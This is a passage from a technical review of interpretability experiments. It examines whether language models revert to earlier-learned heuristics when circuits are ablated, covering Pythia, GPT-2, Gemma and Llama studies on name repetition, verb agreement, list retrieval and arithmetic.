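None of the five models returns to its early preference after ablation. In the Pythia models, the correct name still outranks the repeated one on most prompts. By this measure, the ablated model is a weaker version of the trained model and doesn't much resemble the model from early in training.

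This happens partly because the components that promote the right name are still in place. Other heads also suppress the repeated name, and a separate search of the 160-million-parameter model found 14 that did so. The average that replaced the head may also have kept part of its suppression.

The fourth reason, which matters most for the idea of a hidden heuristic, is that the heads that copied the repeated name at step 2,000 did not keep behaving the same way. Replacing those heads later in training gave a smaller benefit that was no longer consistent, and in the released 160-million-parameter model the heads had become useful. Removing the suppressor cannot restore the early copying if the heads responsible for it now do something else.

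### Why disrupting the second mention does more

Overwriting the residual stream at the second "John" has a much larger effect than removing the suppressing head. It lowers the trained 160-million-parameter model's logit difference to −0.333. The negative sign looks like a return to the early preference, which removing the head did not produce.

The suppressing head is only one of the components that use the information stored at that position. Replacing the head's output leaves that information available to the other components, including the other heads that suppress the repeated name. Overwriting the position in layers 3 to 5 removes the information for every later component, but it also destroys any other information there, such as which name appeared there.

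The early model responds to the same disruption in the opposite way. Dahiya and Blondin overwrote four positions with random vectors the same size as the originals and measured how much the logit difference changed.

| Position overwritten | Change at step 2,000 | Change when fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| First mention of the repeated name | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| Second mention of the repeated name | +0.920 | −4.126 |
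| The right name | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| The token after the first mention | −0.815 | −4.450 |

Disrupting the second mention moves the early model from −0.753 to +0.167, so the early and trained models both end up close to indifference, having started with opposite preferences. The early preference for John and the later preference for Mary evidently both depend on the information at that position, so removing it to disable the later preference cannot expose the early one.

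The first row of the table gives more support to the idea that a trained model still contains a copying rule. Overwriting the first "John" improves the logit difference by about 2 at both stages, even though it should also make the repetition harder to detect. That position probably still pushes the trained model somewhat towards John, though not necessarily through the same heads as early on.

#### The same component can hurt and then help

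The later circuit also uses parts of the model that contributed to the early error, such as the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. At step 1,500, replacing this layer's output with its output on a prompt without repetition improved the logit difference by 1.123 in one run and 1.472 in the other. In the fully trained models, the same replacement lowered it by 4.081 and 4.607.

In the trained 160-million-parameter Pythia model, replacing the first MLP layer's output reduced the suppressing head's attention to the second mention from 0.93 to 0.68. The direct connection between that layer and the head carried none of this effect, so the information must reach the head through components in between. The early computation of repetition persisted after suppression developed, and the suppressing head came to depend on it. Removing such a shared component damages both the heuristic and the circuit.

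### A heuristic that survives training

Early rules do not always change beyond recognition. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 37.8-million-parameter transformer to find the value of a variable in a short program. A cut-down example would be

b = 4, c = 7, k = 2, j = k, w = j, and then the question "w"

The answer is 2, which the model can find only by tracing w to j, j to k, and k to 2. The real programs had 16 lines of this kind, up to four steps to trace, and other chains of variables that did not lead to the answer.

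The model learned in three stages. At first it had learned only to answer with a digit, and it was right about 12 per cent of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent when the model began to favour the number on the first line or the number on the second, if there was one. In the example, these two rules give 4 and 7. They worked so often because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. Later in training, the model learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy eventually passed 99.9 per cent.

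To see how the answer reached the end of the program, Wu and colleagues made a copy of each program with a different number at the start of the relevant chain. They then inserted the residual stream from the copy into the run on the original, at one position and layer at a time. If the model gave the new number, the information that determined the answer was passing through that position and layer.

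When the answer was on the first line, the model moved the number almost straight to the end of the program, right after the first layer. Inserting the new number there changed the answer more than 80 per cent of the time, both early in training and at the end of training. When the answer was further down, the model moved the number from one line of the chain to the next across layers 6 to 9. The second-line rule mattered only early in training.

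Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism sits on top of the first-line heuristic and overrides it when the two give different answers. The first part is well supported, since the heuristic clearly survives. The evidence for overriding is weaker, because the researchers changed only the number that the correct chain led to. When the answer was on line 3, for example, they changed line 3 and left line 1 alone. The experiment therefore does not show whether the number on line 1 also reached the end of the program in those cases and had to be overridden. The model might instead use the heuristic only when it applies.

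An ablation could distinguish these possibilities. The study found that a few heads in layers 6 to 9, including head 5 in layer 6 and head 3 in layer 8, carry the number along the chain. A researcher could remove these heads and test the model only on programs where the first-line rule is wrong. If the heuristic is still active, the model should now answer 4 in the example above. Random digits would suggest that it had no competing answer ready. An answer of 4 would still not show whether the circuit had been suppressing the heuristic or outvoting it.

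### A rule that training erases

The best-known example of an early rule that did not survive is a model trained to do arithmetic. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The model first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on all others. Much later, it suddenly began to get new sums right, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

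The general solution represents numbers as waves with a handful of frequencies and adds them using trigonometric identities. Because the frequencies are known, the researchers could remove exactly those components from the logits and measure the loss that remained:

excluded loss = loss on the training sums after removing the circuit's frequencies

The excluded loss, which is the loss on the training sums with the circuit removed, is low if the model still has its memorised answers and high if it now depends on the circuit.

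The excluded loss first fell as the model memorised the sums. It then rose while the general circuit was forming, well before the model improved on new sums. During this period the model had both solutions to the training sums and relied increasingly on the circuit. In a final clean-up stage, the memorised solution largely disappeared. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which penalised keeping memorised answers that the circuit had made redundant.

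Removing the same circuit can therefore have different effects at different points in training. Partway through, the model can still fall back on memorised answers for sums it has seen, but little of that memory is left by the end. In this case, the earlier rule does not affect what the finished model predicts after an ablation.

Memorisation is only partly comparable to "repeat the last number", because it gives the right answer to the training sums and so produces no characteristic wrong token to look for. A high excluded loss also doesn't show which wrong answers the model would give.

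### Removing the early rule instead of the later circuit

These experiments all test what remains when the more sophisticated computation is gone. Chang and Bergen instead removed bigram subnetworks, the small sets of parameters that can predict the next token from the current one. Language models resemble bigram rules most closely early in training, so these subnetworks are a natural place to look for remains of that stage.

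The researchers trained a mask over each model's frozen parameters to find a subnetwork that reproduced bigram predictions, setting all other parameters to zero. About 10 million parameters were enough in every model, whatever its size. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, a subnetwork with only 0.17 per cent of the parameters, excluding token embeddings, gave surprisals that correlated with the bigram rule's at 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

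The subnetworks persisted long after the full model's predictions had diverged from the bigram rule. In the one-billion-parameter model, they matched the rule best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model did. They then became a little harder to extract. The best correlation for subnetworks of half a million parameters fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end of training, perhaps because the model had begun using some of the same parameters for other things.

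Later circuits evidently depend on the bigram subnetwork, whose parameters are mostly in MLP layers, especially the first. As described earlier, removing this subnetwork made the models repeat one frequent token. If the later circuits merely competed with the bigram rule, their predictions should have improved instead.

General breakdown explains the repeated token at least as well as a return to an even earlier stage of training does. Models roughly predict the most common token before they learn bigrams, but a model that has lost its first step in processing the current token also has little left to predict from except overall frequency.

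The subnetwork may also not be a surviving rule. The same search found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.896 in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model with random weights. When trained token embeddings were added to the random weights, the correlation rose to 0.986, about the same as in the trained model. The search can evidently build a bigram predictor from parameters that never served as one. The ablation shows that the trained model depends on the parameters the search selected, but not that it was using them to make bigram predictions.

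### How much the order of learning proves

For a circuit to suppress an older heuristic, three things must be true: the heuristic developed first, the components behind it still promote its token in the trained model, and the circuit lowers that token's logit. The order of learning is evidence only about the first, and a circuit that overrides the heuristic by promoting a different token more strongly could develop in the same order.

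For the repeated-name task in Pythia, there is good evidence for the third claim, that the later circuit suppresses the shortcut. The mature head writes against the repeated name, and transplanting it is enough to reverse the early preference. The second claim, that the shortcut survives, is in doubt because the early copying heads changed their role, so the mature head may be suppressing support for John that comes from somewhere else. For the variable-binding model, there is good evidence that the shortcut survived, but none yet that anything suppresses it.

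The order can also depend on the training data. Dahiya and Blondin trained tiny transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98 per cent of the examples, the right answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the third symbol repeated the first and the right answer was the middle one, so the answer to "a b a" was b. All ten models did worse than chance on the rarer kind for a period during training. A common copying rule with a rare exception is therefore enough to produce the dip below chance.

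When they instead mixed repeated-name examples into ordinary text, the dip depended on how many they added.

| Share of repeated-name examples | Temporary dip below chance | Final accuracy on new names |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no recovery | 28.3% |
| 5% | yes | 90.3% |
| 15% | yes | 91.0% |
| 30% | no | 75.7% |

With 30 per cent, the model learned the task without a visible period of preferring the wrong name, although it did worse on new names. The absence of a dip therefore isn't evidence that a trained model lacks a competing heuristic. A dip also doesn't guarantee that removing a suppressor will reverse the model's preference. On a task that asked for a country's capital after mentioning another country, accuracy fell to 8.3 per cent before recovering to 91.7. Replacing the main suppressing head in the trained model lowered the average logit difference from 1.970 to 0.640, so the model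 still favoured the right answer on average.

The most direct way to test whether an ablated model resembles an earlier version of the model would be to run it and all the training checkpoints on one set of prompts. For each checkpoint, the researcher could measure how far its predictions are from the ablated model's, and whether the two make the same errors on the same prompts. The controls should be random ablations that raise the loss on ordinary text as much as removing the circuit does, because almost any damage makes a model more like a less trained one.

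If the model without its circuit were much closer to an early checkpoint than these controls were, the early behaviour would have returned, but that would not establish that the circuit had been suppressing it. The trigram transformer returns to exactly the bigram predictions when it loses its second head, even though nothing in it had been suppressing them.

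## Comparing fallback across tasks

Each task needs its own test of whether an ablated model goes back to an earlier rule. Comparing results across tasks is harder, because the same change in score can mean a small loss on one task and a complete breakdown on another.

### Why raw effects do not compare

The size of an effect depends on how strong the model's original preference was. Yao and colleagues found a small circuit in Pythia 1B that chooses between singular and plural verbs, and replaced its output with its average output on five kinds of sentence. In the table, the gap is the log-probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

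| Beginning of the sentence | Intact gap | Share of the gap removed | Fall | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard | 6.49 | 67% | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| The guard near the doctors | 3.48 | 78% | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 4.48 | 86% | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 4.30 | 76% | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 4.29 | 73% | 3.1 | 1.2 |

The preference falls most on sentences like "The guard", but only because it is strongest there in the intact model. The circuit supplies a smaller share of the preference on those sentences than on any of the others. Raw falls vary this much even for one circuit in one model, so they are hardly comparable across models and tasks.

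Chance levels differ even more. A model that guesses gets 50 per cent right when the choice is between "is" and "are", 33 per cent with three pronouns, 5 per cent when it must pick from a list of 20 items, and about 0.1 per cent when the answer is any number up to 1,000. An accuracy of 30 per cent after an ablation is therefore worse than guessing on verbs and far better than guessing on arithmetic. A simple correction puts the tasks on one scale:

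corrected accuracy = (accuracy after ablation − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance)

A corrected value of 1 means no damage, 0 means accuracy at chance level, and a negative value means the model is wrong more often than if it guessed. In the pronoun experiment on OLMo-2 1B, where accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.16, the corrected value is −0.29.

The number of candidates also limits what the errors can reveal. If there are k plausible answers and a damaged model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong ones, the share that match any given heuristic will be

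baseline = 1 / (k − 1)

If a model picks a wrong answer at random, the chance that it picks the one a particular fallback would produce is 0.1 per cent with 1,000 candidates, 11 per cent with ten, 50 per cent with three and 100 per cent with two. When the only candidates are two verb forms, the evidence for a fallback therefore has to come from which sentences the model gets wrong.

Researchers remove sets of very different sizes, from one attention head to hundreds of neurons, so each experiment needs its own control that removes a matched random set of components. Dividing the effect by the number of components does not correct for size, because the effects of separate removals rarely add up to the effect of removing everything together.

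### A common protocol

The same five steps can apply to any of these tasks.

1. Name the heuristic before the ablation and write down its answer to every prompt.
2. Use some prompts on which the heuristic and the full task disagree, and others on which they agree. A model that has fallen back should fail when they disagree and still succeed when they agree. If it fails on both, general damage is the likelier explanation.
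3. On the prompts where they disagree, report the ratio of the ablated to the intact logit difference, along with the corrected accuracy.
4. Report the share of errors that match the heuristic, the number of errors, and the baseline for that number of candidates.
5. Repeat all of this for matched random sets and for another task's circuit.

Few published experiments report all of these figures. Most give the overall loss and a control but do not classify the errors.

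### Four conditions for agreement

Subject–verb agreement suits this protocol because each likely heuristic would produce a different pattern of accuracy across the four kinds of sentence introduced earlier, which pair a singular or plural subject with a singular or plural nearby noun.

| Subject | Nearby noun | Agree with the nearest noun | Always singular | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 100% | 100% | 50% |
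| Singular | Plural | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Plural | Singular | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Plural | Plural | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Average | | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All three columns have the same average, so an average accuracy near 50 per cent does not distinguish them. Yao and colleagues use a stricter score for pairs of sentences. A model that guesses on each sentence scores 25 per cent, and a model that follows either heuristic scores zero. The stricter score can therefore show that a model is following a heuristic, but not which one.

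The average logit difference has the same weakness. Suppose that three influences on the verb simply add together:

log p(is) − log p(are) = c + a × S + b × N

S is +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and N does the same for the nearby noun. The number a is the subject's influence, b is the nearby noun's, and c is a constant lean towards the singular. Multiplying by S gives the gap in favour of the correct verb:

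gap = a + c × S + b × S × N

The terms with b and c cancel over the four conditions, so the average gap is a. A model could therefore start to follow the nearest noun, or strongly favour the singular, without changing its average gap. Both influences can be calculated from the gaps in the separate conditions. For example, b is half the difference between the average gap when the two nouns match in number and the average gap when they do not.

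Models follow both heuristics at some point in training. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) tracked the four conditions in Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. At first the models almost always preferred "is" to "are". Then, at around steps 128 to 512, accuracy on plural subjects rose sharply when the following noun was plural but not when it was singular, and accuracy on singular subjects followed by plural nouns fell, as nearest-noun agreement predicts. After that, accuracy improved in all four conditions. The average over the conditions hid the earlier opposite changes.

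The models initially favoured the more common verb form rather than always the singular. With pairs like "know" and "knows", they favoured the plural, which is more frequent in the training data. A test that uses only "is" and "are" cannot distinguish "always singular" from "use the more common form", but adding a verb whose plural is more common would help separate them. Michaelov and Arnett call their analysis exploratory, and they did not ablate any part of the models. Their results give good reason to name these two heuristics in advance, but they do not show that a trained model returns to either.

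### Removing the agreement circuit in Pythia 1B

Research on the mechanism behind agreement began with LSTMs, older networks that read a sentence one word at a time and pass a running memory from each word to the next. Lakretz and colleagues (2019) located components responsible for number agreement in LSTMs in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. These LSTMs have no attention heads, so the components have no direct counterpart in a transformer.

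Yao and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia 1B that consists of one attention head and 18 MLP neurons. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond strongly to plural nouns. The attention head, head 7 of layer 13, carries the information to the last position, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the scores of the verb forms. The main test used 192 pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors".

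Replacing the whole circuit with its average output lowered the average gap from +3.48 to +0.76, a ratio of 0.22. Removing only the head left a gap of +1.15. Even with the whole circuit replaced, the model still favoured the correct verb form on average, making it about twice as probable as the wrong one.

This is compatible with very different behaviour in the four conditions. The values below are invented, apart from the average.

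| Subject, nearby noun | Nearest noun matters (b = 2) | Singular lean (c = 2) | Weak use of the subject only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | +2.76 | +2.76 | +0.76 |
| Singular, plural | −1.24 | +2.76 | +0.76 |
| Plural, singular | −1.24 | −1.24 | +0.76 |
| Plural, plural | +2.76 | −1.24 | +0.76 |
| Average | +0.76 | +0.76 | +0.76 |

Yao and colleagues do not split the ablated results by the grammatical number of the nearby noun, so the results do not show whether the model made nearest-noun errors. Such errors might be expected because the nearby noun is the last word before the verb, so its number is available at the last position without an attention head moving it there. The removed head also takes very little from that noun, with a connection score of 0.016 compared with 0.380 for the subject. The ablation therefore probably leaves most of the information the model would need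 to follow a nearest-noun rule.

A further hint is that the intact model, which got 94.8 per cent of the pairs right, made its errors in sentences where the nearby noun differed in number from the subject. A strong lean towards the singular looks less likely, at least before the ablation, because the intact gap was +3.61 for singular subjects and +3.35 for plural ones, which puts c at only 0.13.

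The singular default depends heavily on the replacement value. The ten neurons at the subject have activations near zero for singular nouns and for words that are not nouns. One of them, in layer 9, averages −0.11 on singular nouns and 3.55 on plural ones. On the dose scale described earlier, setting it to zero gives a dose of about +0.94 for singular subjects, which changes almost nothing, and −0.94 for plural subjects, which is close to a full swap. Zero ablation would therefore push every sentence towards a singular verb, much as it pushed every statement towards "false" in the earlier example. The balanced average that Yao and colleagues used avoids this problem.

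As a control, Yao and colleagues left the circuit intact and replaced the activity of the other neurons in the same layers and positions with their activity on randomly chosen sentences. The gap stayed at +3.68 when the random sentence's subject had the same number as the original subject, and +3.54 when it had the opposite number. This is good evidence that the circuit carries most of the information about number, although this test differs from removing a random head and 18 random neurons.

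Five of the eight neurons at the last position work against the correct verb, and removing just those five widened the gap by 24.7 per cent. Removing the whole circuit removes these neurons too, so the total effect understates how much the rest of the circuit supports the correct verb. Another task's circuit might contain no such neurons, which is another reason to look at individual contributions before comparing totals.

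Adding an adverb before the verb could distinguish nearest-noun agreement from a rule that depends only on the preceding word. In "The guard near the doctors often", the nearest noun is plural but the preceding word has no number. However, the circuit has much less control over the verb in such sentences. Swapping in its activity from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number moved the model's preference only 42 per cent of the way to the other verb, compared with 83 per cent without the adverb. Before using these sentences in a fallback experiment, a researcher would need to find which other components affect the verb.

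### Redirecting attention in GPT-2 Small

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four heads in GPT-2 Small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. They forced these heads to attend only to a nearby noun, rather than removing the heads. This should both remove information about the subject and supply information about the wrong noun.

The 48 test sentences all included "is" or "are", as in "The flower by the bed is". The model then had to choose between a word that suits the subject, such as "blooming", and one that suits the nearby noun, such as "made". To score the choice, Timkey and Linzen compared it with the model's choice in two shorter sentences:

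subject preference = (P − P_near) / (P_subject − P_near)

P is the probability of "blooming" when the only options are "blooming" and "made". P_subject is the same probability after "The flower is", and P_near is the same probability after "The bed is". If P_subject is 0.9, P_near is 0.1 and P is 0.85, the subject preference is 0.94.

This scale is useful for comparing tasks because both ends have a fixed meaning. At 1, the model behaves as if the subject were the only noun, and at 0, as if the nearby noun were the only one. On the usual ratio of logit differences, complete fallback has no fixed value, because the value depends on how strongly the heuristic favours its own answer. A ratio of 0 means only that the model favours neither answer.

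The average subject preference fell from 0.94 in the intact model to 0.72 after the intervention. The model moved less than a quarter of the way towards treating the wrong noun as the subject, even though all four heads were attending to that noun.

Timkey and Linzen also redirected 500 random sets of four other heads. On the two-word measure, the random sets had a larger effect than the four chosen heads in 12.3 per cent of simulations, so the difference is not statistically significant. On a measure that used the whole next-word distribution, the figure was 3.5 per cent, which is narrowly significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the model also carry information about the subject, or that the chosen heads mattered more earlier in training. GPT-2 has no public training checkpoints for testing the second idea.

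The study cannot detect nearest-noun agreement errors, because the prompt already contains the verb and the score is based on the meaning of the word after it. So neither this study nor the one on Pythia shows whether a transformer starts making verbs agree with the nearest noun when it loses its agreement circuit.

The two studies also found different effects from intervening on a few heads. One head accounted for about two-thirds of the agreement gap in Pythia 1B, while redirecting four heads in GPT-2 Small had a modest effect. This may be partly because the researchers chose the heads differently. Yao and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of intervening on them, whereas the GPT-2 heads came from earlier research that selected them by where they attend. The models, interventions and scores also differ, so the selection method may not be the reason.

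### Finding an item in a list

Errors are much more informative when a task has many possible answers. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models find one item among up to 20 pairs or triples. A short example is "Eve wants milk, Sam wants rice, Lou wants soup, Kim wants cake. What does Kim want?"

Researchers found three mechanisms the model can use to answer. It can look up the pair's position in the list, look up the item that goes with the name, or follow a pointer directly to the answer. To separate these mechanisms, they inserted the residual stream at the last position of a second prompt into the run on the first prompt. A suitable second prompt would be "Sam wants milk, Eve wants soup, Lou wants rice, Kim wants cake. What does Eve want?"

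| Mechanism | Information from the second prompt | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The second pair | rice |
| Name | Eve | milk |
| Direct pointer | soup | soup |
| No effect of the swap | none | cake |

Each mechanism gives a different answer to these prompts, so the model's output shows which one it used. Few of the ablation experiments on other tasks have prompts that distinguish between mechanisms this clearly.

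In lists of 20, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model relied almost entirely on position for items near the beginning and end. For items in the middle, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers, and the name or the direct pointer mattered more. Answers that matched none of the three predictions usually came from a place close to the one the position mechanism indicated. The pattern was similar in nine models of up to 72 billion parameters.

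Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran one variation that comes close to a fallback experiment. They changed the second prompt so that its name or answer did not occur in the first, so the corresponding mechanism could not find a match. The model then relied on position, and its answers scattered around the indicated place in the list. These errors fit the rule "answer from about the right place", which is simpler than looking up a name because it does not depend on the identity of anything in the list.

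Another explanation was that the model is blocked from outputting words absent from the prompt. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the same swap one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer. The model then output the absent word, which is evidence against such a block.

This is moderately good evidence that the model shifted to a simpler rule, but not that something had been suppressing a hidden rule. Position already influenced the intact model, and the experiment disabled a signal rather than a component. However, the mechanisms interact. When the name pointed to a place near the one indicated by position, the name's influence grew and position's shrank, so the output may depend on more than a simple sum of their effects.

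The study also includes a table of ablations on a formula that Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted to the language model's answers. The formula has a bell curve around the indicated position and a separate spike for each of the other two mechanisms. The full formula's similarity to the model's answers was about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out the bell curve lowered it to about 0.67. This shows that a good description of the answers needs the bell curve, but it doesn't show what the model would do without one of its own components.

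In a more direct intervention, Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the name or object in the question. In layers 11 to 16 of the small Gemma model, this lowered accuracy from 98 to 37 per cent, and blocking the next token as well lowered it to 8 per cent. They did not classify the wrong answers. If errors were spread evenly across the 20 items, about 11 per cent would fall next to the right answer, so a much higher share would be clear evidence of a fallback to approximate position.

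### Arithmetic as many small rules

The arithmetic circuit itself seems to consist of simple rules, so it does not fit the comparison so far, which has assumed one circuit and one simpler rule. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, and most of its detailed results come from Llama-3-8B. One neuron was most active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to an even first number or to other patterns in the inputs. Each neuron adds a little to the score of the right answer.

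Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on an operation, and that 91 per cent of these neurons fitted a recognisable rule. They then set all the neurons for one type of rule to zero and tested 100 prompts where the rule applied and 100 where it did not. Accuracy on the first set fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95 per cent. For most rules, it fell less on the second set.

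In a second experiment, the researchers removed neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed an equal number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they tested.

Both experiments have good controls and provide strong evidence that the rules contribute to the answers. However, the main results do not include a classification of the wrong numbers, so they do not show what the model falls back on.

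Because many rules remain after one type is removed, the model will probably give an answer that satisfies the remaining ones. For "226 − 68", where the right answer is 158, a model that lost the rules about the size of the result but kept those about its last digit might answer 148 or 258. If it lost the last-digit rules but kept the size rules, it might answer 153 or 161. A researcher could therefore score each property of a wrong answer separately, replacing the "share of errors that match the heuristic" with the share in the right range, the share with the right last digit, and so on, each with its own chance level.

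Errors of this kind would occur when a wrong number gets more support than the correct one. They would not require suppression of the correct number, since the rules mostly add support to the same number. The intact model's mistakes fit this account. The prompts it got wrong had more applicable neurons than the prompts it got right, but those neurons gave the correct number slightly less total support.

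### Content and structure in everyday reasoning

It can also be unclear which of two computations is the heuristic. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people and language models short everyday problems with two possible answers. In one, a bowl of soup is on a table when someone turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The structure of the situation favours "colder", but the association between soup, stoves and heat favours "warmer".

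To find the heads behind each kind of reasoning, the researchers changed each problem in small ways. Some changes were to a relation that should affect the answer, such as "North" to "South", and others were to a detail that should not, such as a painting to a mountain. The researchers then transferred each head's output from the changed problem to the original. They classed the heads with the largest effect on the answer as abstraction-sensitive when the relation had changed, and as content-sensitive when the detail had changed.

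If association is the fallback, removing the abstraction-sensitive heads should make the model rely on it. Its answers might also become more like people's, since people make many of the same associative errors. Studdiford and Lupyan set either the top abstraction-sensitive heads or the top content-sensitive heads to zero in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and measured how well its answers matched human accuracy on each problem. Removing content-sensitive heads reduced the match most, while removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing random heads did. Across 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more than the other removals did.

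The computation that looks like the shortcut apparently supports many of the right answers as well as the wrong ones. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that pattern matching is how neural networks solve problems, and that it is "neither shallow nor a fallback mechanism". If they are right, treating content as the lower-level rule would be a mistake on this task.

However, some of the larger effect could be due to the heads' position in the network. The content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers than the abstraction-sensitive ones, and damage to earlier layers is often less specific. The random heads came from all the remaining heads, with five draws for each number of heads removed, and the study does not describe matching them by layer.

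The published scores also don't show whether the model falls back on association. A lower match with human answers could mean more associative errors, fewer of them, or more random answers. A better test, based on the four-condition design for agreement, would compare problems where association gives the right answer with problems where it does not. If the model falls back on association, removing the abstraction-sensitive heads should lower accuracy only on the problems where association is wrong.

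A model that loses the attention heads that select an answer may partly go back to refusing, so the behaviour that re-emerges after an ablation need not be a simple heuristic.

### The evidence by task

The ratings in the last column concern only fallback, so an experiment can give strong evidence that a component matters and still receive a low rating. "Not measured" means the published results do not include the figure.

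| Task and model | Intervention | Expected heuristic | Observed result | Errors that match the heuristic | Control | Evidence of fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence continuation, GPT-2 Small | Removed all heads outside the repeated-name circuit | Repeat the last item | Ratio of −0.07 to −0.16 | Not measured | No random set of the same size | Weak |
| Free writing, GPT-2 Small | Removed six induction heads | Repeat recent words | Repetition rate rose by 0.31 | No single right answer | Random heads, not matched for damage | Weak, since looping could explain it |
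| Exact copying, Llama-2-7B | Removed 32 token-copying heads | None | Paraphrase | Does not apply | Removed concept-copying heads instead | None, since the surviving ability is more abstract |
| Repeated name, Pythia 160M | Removed the main suppressing head | Repeated name | Ratio of 0.30, right name still ahead | Not measured over the whole vocabulary | Comparison with early checkpoints | None for a full return to the early preference |
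| Pronouns, OLMo-2 1B | Removed 11 heads that link occupation and pronoun | Most recent pronoun | Accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.16, below chance | Not measured | Random heads lowered accuracy by 0.07 | Moderate |
| Variable binding, small transformer | No ablation | Number on the first line | The first-line route survives training | Not measured | Not measured | Untested |
| Verb agreement, Pythia 1B | Removed one head and 18 neurons | Nearest noun or more common verb form | Ratio of 0.22, correct verb still ahead | Not measured | Replacing other neurons hardly changed the gap | Untested |
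| Meaning of the subject, GPT-2 Small | Redirected four heads to the nearby noun | Treat the nearby noun as the subject | Subject preference fell from 0.94 to 0.72 | Verb errors not measured | 500 random sets, with mixed results | Weak |
| Finding a list item, Gemma 2 2B | Disabled the name or direct pointer | Answer from about the right position | Answers scattered around that position | Pattern reported, but not as a share of errors | Same swap one layer later | Moderate, though no component was missing |
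| Finding a list item, Gemma 2 2B | Blocked attention to the question's name or object | Answer from about the right position | Accuracy fell from 98% to 37% | Not measured | Blocked other connections | Untested |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3-8B | Removed neurons for one type of rule | Number that fits the remaining rules | Accuracy fell from 95% to about 66% | Not measured | Prompts to which the rule does not apply | Untested |
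| Everyday reasoning, Gemma 4 12B | Removed abstraction-sensitive heads | Answer by association | Match with people fell less than with random heads | Not measured | Random heads, no layer matching described | None |
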